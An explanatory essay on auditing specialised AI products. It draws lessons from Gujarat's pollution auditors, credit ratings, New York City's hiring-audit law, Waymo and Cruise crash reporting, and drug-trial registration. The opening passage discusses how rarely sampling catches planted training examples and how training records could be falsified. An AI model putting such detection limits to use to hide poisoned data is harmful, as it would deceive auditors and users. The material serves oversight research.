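AI can reduce the work of reading training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 conversations from their training data. It flagged planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they made up more. Sampling is much less reliable when suspicious examples are rarer. A random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one if they make up 3% of the data, but only about a 10% chance if they make up one in a thousand.

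Records help only if they are complete and genuine, and a dishonest company could edit them. Proofs of training address this weakness. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. A checker then repeats parts of the training with the declared data and compares the results with the saved copies.

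Repeating 2% of the training takes about 2% of the original computing. But if a company falsified 10 of the 1,000 stretches of training, a checker who repeated 20 at random would have only an 18% chance of picking a falsified one. The results also never match perfectly, because of small differences between computers, and the checker has to see the data.

A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove that it carried out a stated calculation on data with a particular fingerprint, without revealing the data. But these proofs are slow to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues took 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 examples, for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took about an eighth of a second. At that speed, proving one pass through 60,000 examples would take 39 days,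 and the language models behind many assistants are hundreds or thousands of times larger. As of 2026, no company selling a specialised assistant appears to offer such a proof.

Even a perfect proof would show only which data and calculations produced the model. Suppose the company behind the drug assistant proves that drug manufacturers wrote 60% of the assistant's training documents. The company may have chosen those documents to please sponsors or because they were free, and the proof would be the same either way. It could also prove that its reward gave no weight to advertising income, even if it had rewarded answers that doctors spent longer reading, which could raise that income. An auditor would still need the company's emails and design documents to find out why it chose that measure.

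## Can the checkers be trusted, and who should pay them?

In most industries the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to overlook a bonus for sponsors' studies. The best evidence on how much this matters is a randomised trial among Indian factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke, and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. No auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

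The low prices of audits suggested that many were partly made up. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then roughly $480), but properly sampling a typical textile factory cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half kept the old system, and the researchers made four changes for the rest:

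- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

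Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of factories above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where a factory looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

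Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new rules, where lying no longer helped them win business. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the more truthful reports.

Factories under the new system also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research network. That average depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect was about half as large. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Gujarat's regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for pollution many times over the limit, so factories slightly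 above it had little to fear from an honest report.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, however the fee was paid.

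In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and factories pay a fixed price. J-PAL has an interest in presenting this as a success, and its case study does not report how accurate the audits have been since.

### Which reforms would work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest to copy. A 0.5% levy on revenue would raise $1.5 million a year for audits from a company with OpenEvidence's estimated annual revenue of $300 million. The company would still bear the cost, but it could not withhold the next fee from an auditor who displeased it.

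Random assignment needs a supply of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and measuring smoke is a standard skill. Far fewer organisations can understand a company's ranking code and training records, and each would need weeks to learn an unfamiliar system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning a client's business is expensive. An AI company might also reasonably object to an auditor that had just spent a year auditing its closest rival.

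Re-checking software should cost less than re-checking chimneys. If the first auditor asks a drug assistant 10,000 matched questions, a second team can ask the same version of the product a random 2,000 of them. The company would have to keep a copy of that version, because otherwise it could blame any disagreement between the two audits on an update.

Paying for accuracy is harder, because it needs a correct answer to compare with. One exists for a count of recommendations, but not for a judgement about whether managers meant to favour sponsors. The regulator could instead test auditors by planting a known bias in a copy of the product and seeing who found it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes what the inspector is supposed to observe. Doing this at a factory might mean releasing pollution on purpose, but a regulator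 can plant a bias in a drug assistant by adding one line to its system prompt.

Even honest audits would help AI users less than they helped Gujarat's rivers unless somebody acted on the findings. Regulators in Gujarat could cut off a polluting plant's electricity, but nobody can do that to a shopping assistant that favours sponsors, so an unfavourable report would have to work mainly by driving customers away.

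### Ratings agencies and Arthur Andersen

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They once charged the investors who used the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing the ratings that both agencies gave to the same corporate bonds.

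While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as we would expect if a conflict of interest had influenced it.

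However, a later study of the same switches, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. The higher ratings may therefore have contained more information, perhaps because issuers' fees paid for more analysis. Both studies can be right, since an agency can be slightly generous to everyone and still rank borrowers well. In a pass-or-fail audit, though, slight generosity can change the result for a company near the line.

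Charging the people who rely on a rating doesn't remove the conflict either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters favour the positions of the investors who pay them, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors can counteract this. Hospitals might put similar pressure on an auditor of medical AI. A hospital still choosing an assistant would want to know its faults, but a hospital that had just installed one for 5,000 doctors might prefer a favourable audit.

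Some people expect auditors to stay honest to protect their reputations. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, makes this argument in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It says that in accounting, a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen.

Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen's clients left. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm then stopped auditing public companies that year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

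The threat of ruin is real, but it did not prevent the failure. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, which was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so Andersen as a whole had far more to lose than to gain by approving bad accounts. The partners in Houston had a stronger incentive to approve them, because Enron was a hugely important client for them. More than half of the money was for work other than auditing, which gave Andersen another reason to keep Enron happy.

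Congress responded in 2002 by setting up a body that registers, inspects and can fine the auditors of public companies. Congress still let companies choose and pay their auditors.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried compulsory audits for one kind of specialised AI. A law passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023 covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer using one must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

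The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

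*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have notified applicants by email. But many probably decided that the law didn't apply to them.

The law makes that decision easy because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets the score overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different obligations, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Nobody outside can check that description, and when there is doubt, the law favours the employer's account.

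Publishing an audit can also be riskier for an employer than withholding it. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the researchers' concern that lawyers may therefore advise employers to withhold unfavourable audits. As a result, the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

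The city's law also makes the employer responsible for the audit, though the employer usually rents the tool. The company that built the tool has the training data and knows how the tool works, but the law does not require it to share either with the auditor. An employer can therefore commission an audit in good faith and still learn very little about the product.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116, in 44 reports. Some had little to do with how the tool was actually used. Employers may rely on pooled data from other companies, and readers often could not tell whether any of it came from the employer that posted the report. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead, and at least one generated candidates' scores with a random-number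 function. Random scores put about half of every large group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 whether or not the tool discriminates.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming that all of these applicants in an audit belonged to a single group and that the tool had rejected every one of them. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. A milder assumption lowered the figure to 28%, which is still enough to make a clean report doubtful.

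Some auditors were less cautious in their conclusions. One said that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's summary, reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble detecting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

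The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so stricter enforcement would bring it customers. The law firm DLA Piper and RiskTemplate, which sells compliance documents, also gain when employers worry about the law.

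New York's system includes none of the four changes from the Gujarat trial. Employers choose and pay the auditor, nobody routinely repeats the analysis, and an accurate auditor earns no more than a careless one. The law's failure is therefore poor evidence that audits of specialised AI cannot work. The law did give applicants and researchers figures of a kind they didn't have before 2023.

### Four levels of assurance

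"Audit" can mean a two-day review of documents or a year of unrestricted access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The proposal covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general ones.

| Level | Access and scope | Duration | What it can establish | Available now? |
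|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | A limited period | That the system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a wider look at the company | Periodic, with checks after major changes | Company-wide conclusions that depend less on its word | A near-term goal for leading developers |
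| AAL-3 | The company's relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | More sustained monitoring | Stronger conclusions, though deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The deepest access | Continuous | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, no auditor today can rule out deception by a determined company. An AAL-1 audit of the drug assistant might correctly report that the ranking code contained no bonus for sponsors, but the auditor would have seen only the code the company chose to show. At AAL-2, the auditor would also interview engineers and compare their accounts with internal records.

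Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and they want each audit to expire when those conditions change. This would suit specialised systems. A finding that an assistant ignores sponsors should expire if the company rewrites the system prompt, changes the ranking or starts selling a new kind of advert. Automated monitoring could detect many of these changes between full audits.

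Several contributors would benefit if companies adopted the plan. Brundage works for AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, and others work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research or for a company that insures AI. They are well placed to know what evaluators lack, but a proposal from this group was likely to call for more auditing. To their credit, they also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

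### What an audit of loyalty would add

The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An assistant that slightly favours a sponsor's drug over an equally good one could pass on all four, because it might cause no injury and behave as its maker intended. Practice Fusion's certification similarly missed sponsored alerts.

An audit of loyalty would start with who pays the company. For the drug assistant, the auditor would list every payer and read the contracts for any promise about what doctors will see. The auditor would then check the company's records for any advertising data used to train the assistant or rank its answers.

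The auditor should then look at how the company decides which changes to keep. Software companies often give a new version to some users, compare the results and release whichever version does better. Suppose version B raises advertising income by 4% and lowers doctors' ratings by 1%, and the company releases it. Even if the code never mentions sponsors, the record of that decision would show that the company put advertising income ahead of doctors' ratings, and who approved it.

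Staff targets deserve the same attention. If the managers of the answering system earn bonuses for advertising revenue, they have a personal reason to accept a small bias.

Such an audit could support a statement like "advertising data did not enter training or ranking between January and June", but it could not certify that the company was loyal in general. Under Lange's duty to look for harm, the auditor should also count it against a company if it could easily have measured how its adverts affected answers but never did.

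### The 2026 state laws

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Developers must have an outside party check every year whether they are complying with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already regulated such developers but did not require audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

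The Illinois law requires a developer to publish a plan for assessing and preventing catastrophic risks and to update it every year. It also sets rules for the auditor's access, record-keeping and publishing results, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

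Few makers of specialised systems will have to comply with the Illinois law. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as deliberately narrow, aimed at frontier developers above a $500 million threshold. The law's definitions closely follow California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its $500 million threshold refers to the developer's yearly revenue.

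OpenEvidence's estimated revenue would put it below that threshold. UnitedHealth earns far more, but nH Predict, which compares patients with a database of earlier ones, is far less advanced than a frontier model. OpenAI is large enough and builds frontier models, so it will need an audit. But the audit will concern catastrophic risks and need not examine whether adverts affect ChatGPT's answers.

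OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. Anthropic said the bill formalised several things that leading developers already did voluntarily. Their support counts in their favour, since complying with the law will cost them money, but a smaller competitor that grew past the threshold would pay proportionally more.

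The law also reserves the regulation of AI to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Courts could read that provision as preventing Chicago from passing a version of New York City's hiring law. Although the state law introduced audits, it could therefore rule out the kind most relevant to job applicants in Chicago.

California instead regulated the auditors. Transparency Coalition says SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for organisations that verify AI. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Neither requires developers to have an audit, but the register could affect specialised systems if it covers everyone who sells AI audits, including those who check hiring or medical tools. A state that can remove auditors from its register can act against one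 that passes every client, which New York City can't do.

Virginia's HB 797 doesn't go as far. It requires a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators may consider in early 2027. The bill places no duty on the makers of AI systems, narrow or general.

Transparency Coalition commented on the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones, so when it calls them a foundation, it is partly assessing its own work. There is a large gap in the rules for specialised AI, since none of the three states requires the company behind a drug assistant, a shopping assistant or a robo-adviser to let an auditor check it for steering.

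### Evaluators' money, access and staff

Evaluators have often depended on the goodwill of the companies they study. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer fully protected outside researchers, and that company policies often discouraged such research. A researcher who sends thousands of probing questions may break a product's terms of use and lose their account. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that offer deeper access usually negotiate a private contract and can influence what the evaluator studies, when, and how much it publishes.

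In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-level access, which would remove some of these obstacles. It would also make evaluators dependent on the companies in a new way, because an evaluator that builds its work around such access has more to lose if the company withdraws it.

Funding has already damaged trust in one respected evaluator. Epoch AI, a research group, built a set of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath, which it presented as an independent test of AI. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and answers. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, as OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody showed that it had done so. The score may have been sound, but outsiders had less reason to trust it. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, including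 with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models. Funding evaluators through donations removes the direct commercial tie, but donors have views and investments too, and donations would not pay for yearly audits of thousands of specialised products.

Staff ties are harder to avoid. Few people understand how developers train large models, and many of them learned it by working there. Brundage himself used to work for OpenAI. A ban on hiring former employees would leave evaluators without much of the expertise they need. Waiting periods and public disclosure are more practical. They are especially useful when an auditor hopes to join the audited company soon, because the prospect of a job there probably matters more than old friendships.

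The shortage of auditors also weakens independence. In New York City, only 11 auditors produced all the reports that Gerchick and colleagues could attribute, and three of them produced more than half. The signatories of the September 2026 accord must hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and Illinois will add to the demand in 2028. If many untrained firms enter the market, companies will be able to shop for a lenient one. Random assignment will mean little if few firms enter, because the same two or three will keep being chosen.

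The audited companies should therefore fund the audits through a pool they do not control, and a public body should choose the auditor. Otherwise taxpayers would pay to check products that earn their makers large profits, and customers such as hospitals have their own conflicts of interest. The public body would need technical staff and protection from lobbying, both of which would be expensive. Until there are enough auditors to assign at random, the body could at least approve each appointment, fix the fee in advance and have a second team repeat part of the work.

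Bad audits can be worse than none. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed audit system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The centre, a digital-rights group, cites New York City's law as one too narrow to change employers' behaviour. The group gets some of its funding from technology companies, but this warning hardly serves their interests.

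A hospital may stop asking questions once a company shows it a certificate, and the company can cite the certificate as proof of care if it is sued. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have gone further by giving certified developers a legal defence against some injury claims. If the certificate covered only catastrophic risks, a company could still use it to defend itself against a patient harmed by a biased recommendation, even though the auditors had never checked for that bias.

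## Does public reporting make companies more trustworthy?

A hospital that relies on a certificate has to trust whoever issued it. If the company also publishes the evidence, the hospital can examine it, and so can researchers, journalists and rivals.

A public report can help in three ways, though even one that is hundreds of pages long may not help in any of them. Outsiders can check a claim if the company releases the data behind it. Buyers can compare products if every company measures the same things the same way. And a specific written statement makes a later lie easier to punish, because investigators can compare the statement with the company's internal records.

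Two driverless-taxi companies, Waymo and Cruise, worked under the same American reporting rules with very different results.

### Waymo's crash figures

By June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and estimates that human drivers in the same areas have 3.77. Over the full distance, that is about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023, or 82% fewer.

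Outsiders can check the number of crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report any injury-causing crash that happens while a car is driving itself or within 30 seconds after it stops doing so. NHTSA publishes the reports, and Waymo lists the ones it counted, so a researcher can look for omissions.

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far these travel, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and outsiders mostly have to trust the figure. But Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to invent the whole improvement, and people who see its cars every day would probably notice. Overstating it by a quarter would only turn a true 78% reduction into a reported 82%.

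The estimate of the human crash rate depends on several judgements. For example, Waymo raises it to account for injury crashes that are never reported to the police, officially estimated at 32% of the total. Without that adjustment, the calculated reduction in crashes would be about 74%. Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, so anyone who disagrees with these judgements can recalculate the result.

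The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). This is good evidence for Waymo's claim, although IIHS also had to use Waymo's mileage figures.

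IIHS found that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both figures can be right, because they cover different crashes and different years, but a company free to choose which figure to publicise will prefer the larger one.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it says it has driven too few miles for a reliable result. In June 2026 it recalled the software in up to 3,871 vehicles because a car might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). Eight more cars drove into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November and that another three cars drove into closed lanes three days later.

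California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It also filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned police officers' hand signals, a fault Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo still had no remedy except keeping its cars off freeways.

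None of the eleven closed-lane incidents involved a crash or an injury, so reports filed only after a crash would have missed all of them. The city-street figures may be as good as Waymo says, but a passenger who read them would have learned nothing about this danger.

NHTSA is also examining whether a Waymo software update failed to fix another fault, in which the cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo had already said the update was in place when most of these violations occurred, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

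Waymo published its mileage voluntarily, which is some evidence of good faith, but the results are also good advertising. Publishing freeway figures that made the company look bad would be stronger evidence.

Passengers still cannot compare Waymo with its competitors, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS wrote to the regulator, NHTSA, asking it to require standardised mileage reports from every company.

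The crash reports have gaps too. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of a crash confidential. They also have to report a crash only once they have notice of it, so a company can reduce what it has to report by choosing not to collect information about crashes. Ford learned of a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not set up the programme to transmit crash information.

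### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees spoke to NHTSA on a video call the next morning and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon left out the dragging, and so did another report ten days after the crash. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the full video it had requested from Cruise.

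The written report made the omission punishable, because NHTSA's rules specifically require details of what happened after a crash. Cruise paid three penalties:

- $1.5 million to NHTSA.
- A $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.
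- $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which was the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024).

That comes to about $2.1 million, very little for a company on which General Motors spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. California's DMV suspended that permission on 24 October 2023 (The Drive, *GM’s Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*). Cruise then stopped driverless rides nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (ABC7 News, *NHTSA*, 2024). General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

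Despite the penalties, it is unclear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. A law firm hired by the company blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Cruise published these findings. Later, in its agreement with prosecutors, it accepted responsibility for a charge of filing a false record with intent to impede or influence the investigation. A company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial, and Cruise staff had handed over the full video on the day of the first report, which would have been odd in a careful cover-up.

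NHTSA also made Cruise report its mileage, the number of cars it was running and any important software updates. Cruise had been caught leaving something out, so it had to disclose more than companies with clean records.

Cruise's false crash report was discovered because a video of the crash existed and a regulator could demand it. Companies that make AI assistants for recommending drugs have no comparable duty to report a biased recommendation, and nobody would know which records to request.

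### The maker's figures for a sepsis alarm

Epic, which sells the patient-record software used in many American hospitals, offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when few independent tests of it existed. Epic gave its customers accuracy figures between 0.76 and 0.83.

These figures are areas under the curve (AUCs). An AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

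Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or two-thirds, at the alert level the hospital used. It set off alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about seven in eight were false alarms. It identified only 183 cases of sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

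Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers should do before using it. Tuning the alert level would trade missed cases against false alarms, but it would not change the AUC. Differences in what the two sides measured better explain part of the gap. When Wong and colleagues tested how well each score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, the AUC rose to 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. They also used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's.

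The measured accuracy of such a model depends heavily on when it makes its predictions. In a 2024 study of about 77,000 patients, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have learned partly from what doctors did once they suspected an infection.

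None of this shows that Epic lied. A company can report an accuracy figure honestly and still mislead a hospital that doesn't know which patients the figure covers, what definition it uses and what moment it refers to.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022, according to the health news site STAT. It adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Hospitals that follow this advice can rely on a local test instead of Epic's average.

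From January 2025, federal rules required makers of certified health record software to give users standard information about the predictive tools they supply, including how outsiders had validated each tool and who had funded its development. Disclosing funding might have alerted doctors to Practice Fusion's opioid sponsor. But in December 2025, the health department proposed dropping these requirements to reduce the burden on software companies.

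### Drug trials before and after registration

Medicine has much more evidence than AI on what happens when companies test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the research network Cochrane, combines 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by who paid for them. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 in 100 independent studies reported favourable results, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would.

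Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks of method, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. Companies may also pay for large trials only when a drug looks promising, which would produce more successes without any bias.

That innocent explanation fails when companies test their drugs against each other. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) examined trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs and found that the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the sponsored trials. Olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine, depending on which company sponsored the trial. Sponsors could influence the results by choosing the rival drug's dose, the patients, or which findings to emphasise. An AI company comparing its model with a competitor's can similarly choose the prompts, settings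 and benchmarks.

Registration is meant to limit this freedom. Before seeing any results, researchers record in a public database what they will measure, so they cannot quietly switch to whichever measure came out best. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of appearing to work on at least one of ten independent measures.

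Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) looked for the effect of registration in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American public institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials in advance, only two (8%) did.

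Other changes may also have contributed to the fall. Treatment for heart disease had improved, which left new drugs less room to help, and researchers may already have found the easiest successes. Kaplan and Irvin studied only 55 trials and did not randomly assign them to register. But about half of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Without registration, researchers could have presented many of these trials as successes, so registration is a plausible cause of much of the fall.

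Industry funding does not explain the fall in successful trials, since Kaplan and Irvin found that trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to succeed. Public researchers also like good results, and a rule that limits everyone's choices can be applied without working out anyone's motives.

Reporting rules still need enforcement. Since 2007, American law has required many clinical trials to publish their results in the official register, usually within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 64% had published results at all. The regulator could fine offenders more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities did, perhaps because they had staff for the job.

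An AI company could register its tests in advance just as easily. Before comparing how its drug assistant treats sponsors and non-sponsors, it could publish the number of answers it would collect, the difference it would count as bias, and a cryptographic hash of the questions, which would reveal any later change to them. But the company could still run the test privately first and register it only if it liked the result. An outside body that kept the questions from the company until test day would prevent this.

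### What AI companies disclose

The best-known scorecard for AI companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build their general models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. That year, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14.

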